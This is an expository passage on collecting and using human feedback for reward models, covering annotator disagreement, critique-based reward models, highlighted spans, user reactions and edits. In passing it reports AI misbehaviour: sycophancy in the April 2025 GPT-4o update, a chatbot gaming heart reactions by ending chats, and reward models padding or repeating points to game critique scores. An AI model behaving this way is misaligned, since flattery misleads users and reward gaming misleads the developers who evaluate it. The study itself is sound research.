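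Agreement is much lower in unfiltered data. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, obtained the individual labels behind two datasets. Kappa was 0.268 in MultiPref, where four people compared each pair of answers, and 0.389 in HelpSteer2, where the researchers derived preferences by subtracting one answer's rating from the other's. Direct comparisons of largely the same HelpSteer2 answers had a higher kappa, 0.489, which is another reason to be wary of converted ratings. Annotators had opposing preferences on 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, not counting pairs on which everyone's preference was slight.

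Zhang and colleagues then read samples of the divided pairs to find out why annotators disagreed. Length played a part in 38% of the MultiPref cases and 44% of the HelpSteer2 cases. In about a fifth, the prompt was vague and the two answers interpreted it differently. For example, when asked to pretend to be a database server, one model described itself and the other displayed a command prompt. Factual errors and broken outputs featured in only 14% of the MultiPref cases and 24% of the HelpSteer2 cases. Most of these annotators disagreed because they wanted different things, not because they had made a mistake.

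### What independence buys

The standard way to handle disagreement between annotators is to average their judgments, which works under certain conditions. Suppose each annotator picks the better of two answers 75% of the time, and their errors are independent. A majority of three will be right 84% of the time, and a majority of five 90%. If three such annotators all agree, the odds that they are right are 0.75³ to 0.25³, or 27 to 1. If the second and third had copied the first, the odds would be only 3 to 1, the same as for one annotator.

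By the same arithmetic, adding annotators makes the majority label less accurate when each annotator is more likely to be wrong than right. Suppose the worse answer is longer and looks more thorough, so each annotator picks the better one only 40% of the time. A majority of three is then right 35% of the time, and a majority of five 32%. The annotators' errors on this kind of pair are still independent, in the sense that one person's error doesn't predict another's, but they all lean toward the worse answer.

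For ratings, the expected squared error of an average of N scores is

b² + (σ² / N) × (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

Here b is a bias that all the raters share, σ is the spread of their individual errors, and ρ is the correlation between the errors of any two raters. Adding raters doesn't reduce the b² term. With σ = 1 and no bias or correlation, the typical error falls from 1 point for one rater to 0.45 for five and 0.10 for a hundred. If ρ is 0.3 instead, it falls only to 0.66 for five and 0.55 for a hundred.

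A reward model can inherit a preference that its annotators share, such as one for longer answers. The model that Wang and colleagues trained on the English and code samples of HelpSteer3-Preference picked the correct one of two concise answers 85% of the time. When the incorrect answer was longer, its accuracy fell to 60%. The accuracy of a model trained on the multilingual samples fell only from 85% to 78%. The annotators, prompts and languages all differed between the two sets, so the comparison doesn't prove that the first group of annotators favoured length. Still, a reward model can strongly prefer long answers even when each pair has several careful labels.

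### Answers without a settled preference

Averaging also assumes that annotators have preferences. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that annotators often have none. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people will answer questions they have no opinion about, and may answer differently a few months later. People also form opinions on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind.

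Ghafouri and colleagues searched PRISM for pairs of nearly identical material scored by the same person. Of the 683 pairs, 136 (20%) had scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One annotator scored the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. However, only 65 of the 136 pairs involved identical responses, and in the others the annotator may have noticed a real difference. They also report rates of around 55%, apparently from a much larger pool of similar prompts. PRISM shows people several models' answers to one prompt, so many of those pairs probably contain different answers that deserve different scores.

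The researchers read the 44 cases in which the prompt, response and model all matched. They judged that 25 reflected no real opinion, 14 an opinion formed on the spot, four an annotator who was confused or hadn't read the response, and one a real but unsettled view. They had selected all 44 for being inconsistent, so these proportions don't apply to annotations in general.

If the instability is random, averaging deals with it. A person who picks A over B in 75% of contexts has a weak preference for A, which the Bradley–Terry formula represents as a score difference of 1.1. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this but object that some of the variation depends on features that a reward model shouldn't learn, such as the wording of a question.

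Their second dataset, PluriHarms, contains examples of both. 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were, from 0 to 100. Two prompts asked how to find weaknesses in an app, one on behalf of "a security researcher" and the other from someone "studying penetration testing". Of the people who rated both, 22% gave scores more than 30 points apart, but the individual differences cancelled out, and the group averages were 48.2 and 49.3. Two other prompts asked how to tamper with a nuclear reactor's boron controls while defeating its safety systems. Here 24% gave scores more than 30 points apart, and the averages were 79.6 and 64.7. Something in the wording shifted the group as a whole, and averaging about 90 raters per prompt didn't remove the shift. One researcher decided that the two requests were equivalent, but a reader could disagree, since only one mentions ignoring alarms.

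PluriHarms reports that filtering out inconsistent annotators flips the majority harm label for 18.6% of its 150 prompts, but this percentage seems to add together the results of two separate comparisons. The researchers split the annotators at the median of an inconsistency score, then repeatedly drew five people and took a majority vote on whether each prompt scored above 50. Compared with draws from all annotators, the label changed for 17 prompts when they drew only from the consistent half, and for 11 when they drew only from the inconsistent half. Removing the inconsistent half alone would therefore flip the label for about 11% of prompts.

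A deeper problem is that the inconsistency score may penalize people for paying attention to differences between prompts. It measures how much a person's ratings vary across different prompts on the same theme, relative to that person's overall variation. Someone who rates every prompt about child safety 100 counts as consistent, while someone who rates a mild one 20 and an appalling one 95 counts as inconsistent. The less consistent half also rated prompts as less harmful, by 13 points on average. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as evidence that inconsistency is biased rather than random, but it could equally mean that strict raters give high scores to everything on a sensitive theme. The label flips show that the choice of annotators matters, but not that the excluded half had no real preferences, and the researchers leave open whether excluding them would improve a reward model.

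Repeating items is a more direct check. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest showing annotators 5–8% of their items twice, with at least 20 others in between so that they don't recall their first answer. Repeating 5% of items would add $250 to a $5,000 project. Repeats can reveal an annotator who answers at random, but not one who consistently applies a different standard.

### Conditions that annotators share

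Annotators can also share a bias because they work under the same conditions. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) suggests that annotators under prolonged strain, for example from reading about abuse and self-harm, may come to favour answers that offer immediate comfort and validation. The paper has no new data from annotators. Most of the evidence for such strain comes from content moderators, and whether it changes preference labels is unknown. The paper is valuable for working out what would follow if strain did change them.

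Suppose 20% of labels come from people under strain, and strain raises the probability of preferring the comforting answer by 15 percentage points. The overall preference for that answer then rises by 0.20 × 0.15, or 3 percentage points. If the true split was 50–50, the reward model is trained on a 53–47 split and learns a score difference of 0.12. Training the policy can magnify this small difference. For an ideally trained policy, the odds of giving the comforting answer increase by a factor of exp(0.12/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model, so at λ = 0.1 the odds more than triple.

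Collecting more labels under the same conditions wouldn't remove the average shift of 3 points, even if the annotators' errors are otherwise independent. It would only measure the shift more precisely.

Correlation between annotators also makes their average less precise. If 1,000 annotators work in groups of 200, and the correlation within each group is 0.1, the standard correction for clustered samples divides 1,000 by 1 + 199 × 0.1. Their average is then about as precise as that of 48 independent people. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk chose 0.1 for illustration, and nobody has measured this correlation among people who label preferences. But the example shows why a developer might prefer 50 annotators from several employers and countries to several hundred from one office. A developer with timestamps and annotator identities could also check whether preferences drift during a shift or after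 a run of distressing prompts.

### Experts with different standards

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 chatbot responses to invented messages about conditions such as depression, psychosis and ADHD. The psychiatrists practised with the scales together for 90 minutes, then worked separately without knowing which model had written each response. They scored every response from 1 to 5 on eight factors, including the severity of potential harm, empathy, and how clearly the chatbot acknowledged its limits.

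The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, roughly the share of variation in the scores that comes from differences between the responses rather than from the raters. It ranged from 0.087 to 0.295 across the factors, and values below 0.40 are poor under a common guideline. Raters disagreed most about responses that risked reinforcing hallucinations or supporting suicidal thoughts, and least about responses on ADHD.

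The lowest figure, 0.087, was for acknowledging limits. One psychiatrist, Rater C, gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2, including 163 of the 170 that Rater A scored 4. The two raters were applying clear but different rules. In interviews, Rater C reported giving high marks only when the chatbot explicitly reminded the user that it was an AI and not a professional. Rater A was satisfied if the response didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help.

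Averaging would make these scores more stable. By the usual formula, the average of three psychiatrists' ratings has a reliability of 0.22 on this factor, and the average of 16 similar psychiatrists' ratings would reach 0.60. But the average would be a compromise between two rules. A reward model trained on it would learn to give a middling score to a response that one psychiatrist considers fine and another considers inadequate, so it would represent neither psychiatrist's judgment. Three raters chosen for their different backgrounds can't show how common each view is among psychiatrists, but they do show that experts using the same rubric can still apply different standards.

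Comparisons would remove the effect of differences in generosity between raters, which partly explain the low correlations. If Rater A is more generous than Rater C, that doesn't affect which of two responses each prefers, because each rater applies the same standard to both. Comparisons wouldn't settle whether an explicit reminder is necessary, and they would make that dispute harder to see because a comparison doesn't include the rater's reasons.

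Ordinary reward models also hide such disputes. Zhang and colleagues found that models trained on majority labels favoured one answer almost as strongly when annotators were divided as when they agreed. Training on every individual label didn't fix this. A model that predicts a range of scores for each answer, instead of a single number, was better at distinguishing the pairs that divided annotators from those they agreed on. Training such a model requires individual labels, which many datasets omit. In the psychiatrists' case, a simpler option is to ask raters whether the response states that it comes from an AI. Raters A and C would probably agree on that, and the developer could then decide openly how much it should count.

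## Comments, marked passages and user reactions

The psychiatrists' scores showed that they disagreed, but it took interviews to find out why. A choice between two answers provides even less information than a score, at most one bit. If one sentence in a twelve-sentence answer gives a wrong date, an annotator who notices will prefer the other answer, but the label applies to all twelve sentences equally. Marking the faulty sentence can add as much as log₂ 12, or about 3.6 bits, and choosing from a list of 19 possible complaints can add as much as 4.2 more.

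Written comments and marked passages supply this information directly. User reactions mostly don't, but they cost nothing to collect, and a popular product generates many of them.

### Reward models that write critiques

It is not obvious how to use comments to train an ordinary reward model, since it only outputs a number. A *generative reward model* is a language model that writes a critique of two answers and then names the better one. Developers usually train it by reinforcement learning on preference labels, rewarding it whenever it names the answer the annotator preferred. But a random guess is right half the time, so this also reinforces bad critiques that happen to end in the right verdict. In the South African example, a model could choose the Ramaphosa answer for being longer and still earn the full reward.

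Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, compared models' critiques with the reasons that HelpSteer3's annotators wrote beside their choices. When Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the right answer, its critique failed to match the annotator's reasons 26% of the time. The figure was 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a specialized reward model with 7 billion parameters. A critique can differ from the annotator's and still be correct, so these figures may overstate how often the models picked the right answer for bad reasons.

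Their method, RM-NLHF, rewards the critique as well as the verdict:

1. The reward model makes eight attempts at each pair, each with a critique and a verdict.
2. Another language model, GPT-5 mini, extracts the core arguments from each critique and from the annotator's comment, and measures how far they overlap.
3. An attempt earns 0 for a wrong verdict and 1 for a right one. A right verdict also earns a bonus if the overlap is above 0.5.
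4. Training makes the attempts that scored above the group's average more likely.

The overlap is an F1 score, 2pr / (p + r), where p is the share of the model's points that the annotator also made and r is the share of the annotator's points that the model made. Suppose the annotator made two points and the model makes three. F1 is 0.4 if one point matches, which gives no bonus, and 0.8 if two match. The team first used r alone, and the model learned to list as many points as possible. With F1 and longer training, the model learned to repeat the same point, so the team prompted GPT-5 mini to check for repetition.

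The human comments matter here because language models grade critiques poorly without them. On 49 critiques that the researchers had hand-labelled, GPT-5 mini was right 49% of the time when it judged a critique directly and 86% of the time when it compared the critique with the annotator's comment.

Only 36,255 of the 164,062 training pairs (22%) had human critiques. For the others, an additional model predicts the reward that a critique would have received. The team trains this model on the pairs with human critiques and keeps updating it because the reward model's critiques change during training. A 7-billion-parameter reward model averaged 61.6 on seven benchmarks when trained on labels alone and 63.4 when trained with critiques as well. (The paper reports 64.8 for the latter, which doesn't match the seven scores it lists.) The team also used both reward models to train chatbots. Language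 models judging the results preferred the chatbot from the critique-trained reward model 52% of the time and the other 39%, with the rest ties.

### From comments to checklists

RM-NLHF reduces each comment to a yes-or-no bonus, which discards most of what the annotator wrote. *EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead turns the comment into a short list of points that a good critique should cover. A large language model, Qwen3.7-Max, writes these lists from the comments. A smaller model then learns to write them from just the prompt and the two answers, so it can produce lists for pairs that have no comment.

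Another small model checks the reward model's critique against the list and marks each point as matched, missing or incorrect. With m, u and e for the number of points in each category, the critique's score is

2m / (2m + u + 2e)

A critique that matches three points, omits one and gets one wrong scores 6/9, or 0.67. Omitting the last point instead of getting it wrong would raise the score to 6/8, or 0.75. As in RM-NLHF, only critiques with the right verdict receive this extra reward.

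The list also helps when all eight attempts reach the wrong verdict. They then earn the same reward, so the reward model learns nothing from the pair. EnGRICH gives the model one of its failed critiques along with the marked list, and has it try again without revealing which answer people preferred. If the new attempt reaches the right verdict, it replaces the failed one.

Li and colleagues used 60,000 pairs, of which 12,000 (20%) had human critiques, and trained two reward models with each method. These are the averages over seven benchmarks:

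| Starting model | Labels alone | RM-NLHF | EnGRICH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 65.93 | 66.25 | 69.22 |
| Gemma3-12B | 67.44 | 67.21 | 70.32 |

EnGRICH gained about three points over labels alone, while RM-NLHF made almost no difference. Li's team ran RM-NLHF themselves, with about a third as many pairs as its developers used, so their result isn't decisive. But the developers' own gain was also small, and the simplest way of using comments doesn't seem to achieve much.

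Both teams found that comments on part of the data help only if the method extends them to the pairs without comments. When Li's team restricted the critique-based training to the 12,000 pairs with comments, the Gemma model's average dropped to 67.4, the same as with labels alone. When half of the pairs had comments, Wang's team rewarded critiques on that half and only verdicts on the other half, and the resulting model did worse than one trained with labels alone.

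It is less clear how much of EnGRICH's gain comes from the annotators. Results improved steadily as Li and colleagues raised the number of commented pairs from 0 to 12,000. But each added comment also involved more work by Qwen3.7-Max, a far larger model than the two being trained, so some of the improvement may come from that model's knowledge.

Developers can also use comments to train the policy, with each training example made up of a prompt, a comment on a first answer, and a revised answer. According to the survey *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), early studies trained only on the revised answer, while later ones kept the comment in the input so that the model would learn how to act on it. However, a model trained this way may also follow incorrect comments.

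### Marked passages

A comment on a long answer may not make clear which sentence it refers to. CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, had annotators highlight the passages they liked or disliked in answers from Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. The model had answered demanding questions about restaurant reviews, news stories, Wikipedia pages and AI papers. For each highlight, annotators ticked reasons from a list of 20 likes and 19 dislikes, such as "It's too wordy". The team had compiled the list from comments in a pilot study. Annotators also chose the better of each pair of answers.

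Across 277 answers, annotators marked 1,303 passages they disliked and only 145 they liked. The same Llama model then rewrote the disliked passages one at a time, from left to right, using the annotator's reasons. An answer with five disliked passages therefore produces a chain of six versions. Each rewrite is paired with the version before it and marked as the better of the two, which gives 1,303 preference pairs in total.

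Annotators spent 455 seconds on a pair of answers with the full procedure and 419 seconds when they only chose the better one. The difference is small, probably because annotators have to read both answers closely either way.

CH-Wang and colleagues used the pairs to train a policy directly, with DPO or a close variant, and did not train a reward model. Four people then compared the resulting models' answers to 40 new prompts. The team converted the 263 judgments into Elo ratings, which are Bradley–Terry scores on another scale.

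| Training pairs | Number of pairs | Human-judged Elo |
|---|---|---|
| Two sampled answers, compared by an annotator | 277 | 1465 |
| Original answer and first rewrite | 277 | 1525 |
| Original answer and final rewrite | 277 | 1612 |
| Single steps, random subset | 277 | 1620 |
| Single steps, all | 1,303 | 1634 |

The 169-point gap between the top and bottom rows corresponds to an expected win rate of 73%. This estimate is rough because there were so few judgments, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 51% to 81%. The models trained on rewrites also had a head start, because the team had first fine-tuned them on the final versions of the answers. This probably explains little of the gap, since the rating after fine-tuning alone was 1377, compared with 1383 for the original Llama model.

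A single pair made from the original answer and the final rewrite did nearly as well as the whole chain of rewrites, and the difference was not statistically significant. Most of the benefit seems to come from rewriting an answer to address specific complaints, whereas two randomly sampled answers may share the same faults.

CH-Wang and colleagues doubt that every step in a revision chain improves the answer. A half-revised answer may be inconsistent in style or aims, and so worse than the version before it. No one compared the versions before training, so the label "better" is an assumption. Anyone training a reward model on such chains should first have people check a sample of the steps, or use only the first and last versions.

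Developers also can't assume that annotators approved of the text they left unmarked. When all the annotators worked on the same 100 items, they agreed moderately on which answer was better (a kappa of 0.47) but hardly at all on the exact passages and reasons. CH-Wang and colleagues point out that nobody had asked the annotators to mark every fault, so one annotator might well have agreed with another's highlights.

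### What users' reactions leave out

Unlike annotators, who judge whatever a developer gives them, users judge answers to their own questions. They may know things that no annotator could, such as whether a recipe worked. But few users react, and those who do are not a random sample.

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen et al., 2025) reports that users of the Meta AI chatbot give a heart to about 0.1% of messages. Hearts are most common in conversations about companionship, recommendations and personal writing, and people often use them to end a chat on a friendly note. Developers can learn very little from the absence of a heart, because the user may have disliked the answer, or liked it and moved on. Similarly, an annotator may leave a draft untouched for reasons unrelated to its quality.

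A thumbs-down is clearer, but it doesn't show whether the answer was false, rude or a justified refusal. Similarly, a programmer may accept suggested code because it is right or because fixing it is quicker than writing it from scratch, and only the later edits would show which.

Han and colleagues trained a reward model to predict whether a message would receive a heart. They labelled each message 1 if it had received one and 0 if it hadn't, and raised the share of hearts in the training data to 10% because the model would otherwise have seen almost none. This makes the predicted probabilities far too high (a message with a true chance of 0.001 scores about 0.1), but in principle it doesn't change which of two messages scores higher. Across ten versions of the chatbot, the average score correlated at 0.95 with the rate of hearts in live use.

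The model predicts hearts well, but optimizing for them had side effects. Han's team trained chatbots on a mix of three scores, weighting helpfulness at 0.7, safety at 0.3, and hearts at varying levels.

| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts from users | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

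The 28% increase amounts to 28 more hearts per 100,000 messages. The chatbot became more cheerful, and the gains were largest in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. Messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have a heart in the training data. The chatbot learned to end conversations, and at the highest weight it sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user who hadn't finished. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

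The reward model also penalized some justified refusals, because people rarely give them a heart, and it was poor at telling true answers from false ones. Filtering the training data barely reduced the bias against refusals, so the team relied on the separate safety score to counteract it. They suggest rewarding predicted hearts in future systems only for answers that already score well on helpfulness. That seems better than adding the scores, because a high chance of a heart could no longer make up for an unhelpful answer.

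Another Meta project gave user reactions a smaller role. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) developed AI characters for social chat on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. They tried to predict five user behaviours but kept two, a thumbs-up and a further message within ten minutes, and used these only to select sampled answers for fine-tuning. Preferences from trained annotators supplied the main reward, because user data remained noisy even after extensive filtering. A further message is close to the project's goal, which was engagement, but for an assistant it may mean that the first answer failed.

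### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. In its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

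OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions, alongside changes to how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the thumbs data probably amplified the shift because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. This was an early assessment, and OpenAI did not report an experiment that isolated the effect of the thumbs data.

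OpenAI's checks before release also relied on user reactions. It tried the update on a small number of users and measured success partly by their thumbs reactions, so the test favoured the same agreeableness that training had rewarded. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and launched the update based on the user results. A developer who trains a model on user reactions needs a different measure to evaluate it.

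Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher who worked on InstructGPT, went further in a comment quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, calling it risky to include thumbs-up data at all because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong. Han's results support the concern, since even the lower weight on hearts reduced helpfulness. But they don't justify ignoring reactions. OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, so a cautious developer could use thumbs-downs to find troublesome prompts and then have annotators judge new answers to them.

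### Follow-up messages

Users sometimes follow a bad response with a message explaining what was wrong. Earlier work found these explanations noisy and hard to use. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) studied whether the explanations help. They used a language model to search real conversations for messages in which the user rephrased the request, asked for clarification, or pointed out a mistake, with or without correcting it.

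Much of this feedback applies only to the person who gave it. If someone asks for a pasta recipe and then adds that it should be vegan, the first recipe wasn't a bad answer to the original question. A second language model classified 47.9% of the feedback as something that should apply to everyone who asks the same thing. A human reviewer agreed with 86% of the 165 classifications they checked.

The researchers then asked two models to improve 1,000 of the original answers, both with and without the user's feedback. With feedback, the share of answers that resolved the user's complaint rose from 70% to 89% for the larger model and from 26% to 53% for the smaller one. These figures are uncertain because another language model judged whether the complaint was resolved, and it agreed poorly with human checks (a kappa of 0.24).

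A controlled version of the experiment is more convincing. The team planted errors in good answers, such as a reversed condition in a piece of code, and generated feedback that described each error. Feedback raised the share of repaired answers from 86% to 96% for the larger model and from 43% to 78% for the smaller one. Agreement with human checks in this version had a kappa of 0.81. The simulated feedback was clearer than most users' messages, though, so the gains may be smaller with real users.

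When a model can fix an answer only with the help of feedback, the original and the fixed answer would make an informative preference pair, but a language model may label that pair wrongly. Don-Yehiya and colleagues collected the cases in which only the version written with feedback had fixed the problem, and asked a strong language model which version was better without giving it the feedback. On real conversations, it picked the fixed version 34% of the time for the larger model's answers and 54% for the smaller model's. On the planted errors, the figures were 55% and 81%. A developer who collects follow-up messages but has a model label the pairs without them could lose many of the users' corrections.

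## Edits and what they reveal about quality

Some users fix a bad answer themselves instead of explaining what was wrong with it. A developer can store the result as an *edit*, which consists of a prompt x, a draft y and the edited version y′. The draft distinguishes an edit from a demonstration, and the prompt is needed to judge whether a change corrected an error or introduced one.

Berger, Exel and colleagues (2024), in *Post-edits Are Preferences Too*, argue that edits contain reliable preferences by construction. In an ordinary comparison, the annotator receives two finished answers and has to decide which is better. An editor starts with one answer and writes the other to improve on it. Translators routinely do this when they correct machine translations, but publishers typically keep only the corrected text and discard the machine's version, so there is no record of what was wrong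 with it.

### Whose draft it was

Edits to drafts from the current policy show which faults that policy has. If the policy keeps inventing sources and editors keep deleting them, each edit pairs an example of that fault with its correction.

When an annotator edits a reference answer that a colleague wrote, for example by tightening a paragraph, the edit corrects a weakness in the colleague's writing, which the policy may not share. A reward model can still learn something about good writing from the original and edited versions, but not where the policy goes wrong. The pair is also of limited use for training the policy directly. As Berger and colleagues point out, preference training changes the relative probability of two texts, so if the policy was unlikely to write either, both can remain unlikely.

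Drafts from an older model are an intermediate case. In *StalePO*, Dhaipule, Kharbanda and colleagues (2026) wanted to improve a newer, stronger translation model using translators' edits of an old system's output. In the English–Hindi data, 55% of the edited versions were closer to the old system's translation, and 24% were closer to the new model's. The editors had repaired the old sentences instead of translating afresh. According to the team, the edited versions were typically worse overall than the new model's own translations, though still better in a few respects, such as following the style guide.

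Standard DPO on these pairs hardly changed the share of translations that passed all seven of the team's quality checks (it fell by 0.4 percentage points). Fine-tuning on the edited versions raised it by 1.8 points, and the team's method, StalePO, raised it by 14.9. StalePO lowers the probability of both the old draft and the edited version, but lowers the draft's more. Other terms in the loss keep the model close to its own original translations. The model can then learn from how an edit changed the draft without imitating the edited version.

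A language model checked the results, but professional translators found a similar gain of 13.8 points on a smaller sample. Accuracy fell by 5.4 points in the automatic checks and 3.5 in the human ones, because the trained model had also learned to simplify phrases that didn't need simplifying.

### Better, but not the best

*Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning* (Shivaswamy and Joachims, 2012) develops a theory of learning from people who return something better than what they received, but not necessarily the best. In each round of *coactive learning*, the system presents an output y for a prompt x, and the user responds with an improved output ȳ, without scoring either one. For example, a user might correct a machine translation, or ignore a recommended film and rent another.

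Let U(x, y) be the value of an output to the user, and y* the best possible output. The feedback is *α-informative* if

U(x, ȳ) − U(x, y) ≥ α (U(x, y*) − U(x, y)) − ξ

The left side is the improvement the user made, and the bracket on the right is the largest improvement possible. In a normal round, the user achieves at least a fraction α of that largest improvement, where α is above 0 and at most 1, and the slack ξ is zero. When the user achieves less, ξ is positive.

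The four answers A, B, C and D from earlier have rewards 0, 1, 2 and 3. If a user edits A into B, the reward rises by 1 point out of a possible 3, which satisfies the condition with α = 1/3. If the same user later edits C into B, the reward falls by 1 point when the condition requires a gain of at least 1/3, so ξ is 4/3 for that round.

The learning algorithm describes each output by a list of numerical features, φ(x, y), and assumes that its value is a weighted sum of them. It starts with all its weights w at zero, presents the output that scores highest under the current weights, and updates them after each response:

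w ← w + φ(x, ȳ) − φ(x, y)

Suppose the features are the number of sources and the number of paragraphs. If a user adds one source and deletes one paragraph, the weight on sources rises by 1 and the weight on paragraphs falls by 1, even if the user cared about only one of those changes.

*Regret* is the difference in value between the best output and the one presented. Shivaswamy and Joachims prove that, averaged over T rounds,

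regret ≤ (ξ₁ + … + ξ_T) / (αT) + 2R‖w*‖ / (α√T)

Here w* is the user's true list of weights, ‖w*‖ is its length as a vector, and R is the greatest length that any output's feature vector can have. The proof compares two ways of measuring the learned weights:

1. The system always presents the output with the highest current score, so the user's version can't score higher. This means that an update never points in the same direction as w, and it adds at most 4R² to the squared length of w. After T rounds, w has a length of at most 2R√T.
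2. Each update also increases the inner product of w and w* by exactly the improvement in value that the user made. After T rounds, the inner product equals the total improvement.
3. An inner product can't exceed the product of the two lengths, so the total improvement is at most 2R√T‖w*‖. By the definition of α, the total regret is at most the total improvement plus the total slack, divided by α. Dividing by T gives the bound.

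Users can't keep making large improvements forever, so if their edits reliably achieve a fixed fraction of the possible improvement, the outputs must be getting close to the best.

Without slack, the regret bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, and no algorithm can beat that rate in general. In the worst case, the same guarantee may require nine times as many edits from users with α = 1/3 as from users who always return the best output. In simulations, though, regret at α = 0.1 was much less than ten times the regret at α = 1, because users who had to deliver only a tenth of the possible improvement often delivered more.

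Harmful edits are a bigger problem, because the slack term in the bound doesn't shrink if they continue. If α is 1/3 and one edit in ten turns C into B, the average slack is 0.13, and the bound never falls below 0.4 reward points per round.

The evidence that people return something better than they were shown comes from web search, with clicks treated as edits. Shivaswamy and Joachims used data from 16 students who had each answered ten questions with Google. They built an "edited" ranking by moving every result a student had clicked to the top, and compared it with the original using relevance judgments from five assessors. The new ranking was better on about 60% of queries and worse on about 10%. Most of the rest were ties because the student had clicked only the top result or nothing, which left the ranking unchanged. The inferred preferences remained accurate for students who had unknowingly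 received Google's top ten results in reverse order. The study is small, and rewriting a paragraph is more deliberate than clicking a link but also changes more things at once.

### Three kinds of training data from one edit

Misra and colleagues point out that one edit supplies a target answer, a preference pair and a cost. Each leads to a different loss, shown here for a single edit, with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) and the prompt left out:

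| What the edit supplies | Loss | What it trains |
|---|---|---|
| Target answer y′ | −ln π(y′) | The policy, by supervised fine-tuning |
| Preference for y′ over y | −ln σ(β ln(π(y′)/π₀(y′)) − β ln(π(y)/π₀(y))) | The policy, by DPO |
| Cost c of the draft | (f(y) − c)² | A model f that predicts costs |

The cost is the *edit distance*, the smallest number of word insertions, deletions and replacements that would turn the draft into the edited version. Misra and colleagues divide it by the length of the draft, so changing 4 words out of 40 gives a cost of 0.1. The cost model is a reward model with the sign reversed, because it predicts the lowest costs for drafts that people would leave alone. Reinforcement learning can then train the policy to produce drafts with low predicted costs.

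The usual theory behind DPO assumes that both answers in a pair come from the model, whereas here a user wrote one of them. Misra and colleagues get around this with an assumption they call the *balance equation*. Write q(y → y′) for the probability that a user who receives y turns it into y′, and π* for the ideal policy, which keeps expected edit costs low without moving too far from the starting model π₀. Then

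q(y → y′) / q(y′ → y) = π*(y′) / π*(y)

If the ideal policy is four times as likely to write y′ as y, users must be four times as likely to edit y into y′ as to do the reverse.

A dataset can contain these two answers for two reasons. Either the model wrote y and the user changed it to y′, or the model wrote y′ and the user changed it to y. The odds that y′ is the preferred answer are therefore π₀(y) q(y → y′) to π₀(y′) q(y′ → y). The ideal policy gives each answer a probability proportional to π₀(y) exp(−c(y)/β), where c(y) is now the expected cost. Substituting this into the balance equation, and the result into the odds, cancels the π₀ terms and gives

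P(y′ preferred to y) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(c(y) − c(y′))/β))

This is the Bradley–Terry formula with −c/β as the reward. (The last line of the published derivation omits the division by β.) If c averages 0.6 for y and 0.1 for y′, and β is 0.25, users prefer y′ with probability 0.88.

The balance equation is a strong assumption. If users often correct a wrong date and nobody ever changes the right date back, the ratio on the left is infinite. The ratio on the right is finite because the ideal policy gives nonzero probability to anything the starting model could write. The Bradley–Terry model has the same problem when preferences are unanimous and is still useful, so it is reasonable to treat the result as an approximation.

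### What each loss is good for

Misra and colleagues also assume that users have a probability of at least γ of producing the best answer, whatever draft they start from. Editing then closes at least a fraction γ of the gap between the drafts and the ideal answers. If γ is 0.3, up to 70% of the gap can remain.

Supervised fine-tuning copies the edited versions, so the remaining gap adds an error to its guarantee, and more data won't remove that error. DPO avoids this error by using only the direction of each edit, but it needs more data if the pairs are a poor guide to other answers the policy might give. Learning from costs works best when costs are easy to predict and the starting model already writes good answers fairly often.

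The team tested fine-tuning and DPO, but not learning from costs, which they found hard to implement. A small Llama model drafted summaries and emails, and a larger language model with a hidden list of preferences played the user. A "strong" user edited each draft to satisfy the whole list, while a "weak" user applied only some of the preferences each time. After training, the strong user edited 200 new outputs from each model. These are the average edit distances, so lower is better:

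| Method | Summaries, strong user's edits | Summaries, weak user's edits | Emails, strong user's edits | Emails, weak user's edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| DPO | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both losses together | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Choosing a policy during use | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

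As the theory predicts, fine-tuning did much better with the strong user's summaries than with the weak user's, and DPO beat fine-tuning on both tasks when the edits came from the weak user. But DPO trained on the strong user's summaries did worse than no training. The combined loss was by far the best for summaries but barely helped with emails edited by the weak user. The method in the last row trains all of these policies and learns from edit costs which one to use. It never came first, but it was always close to the best.

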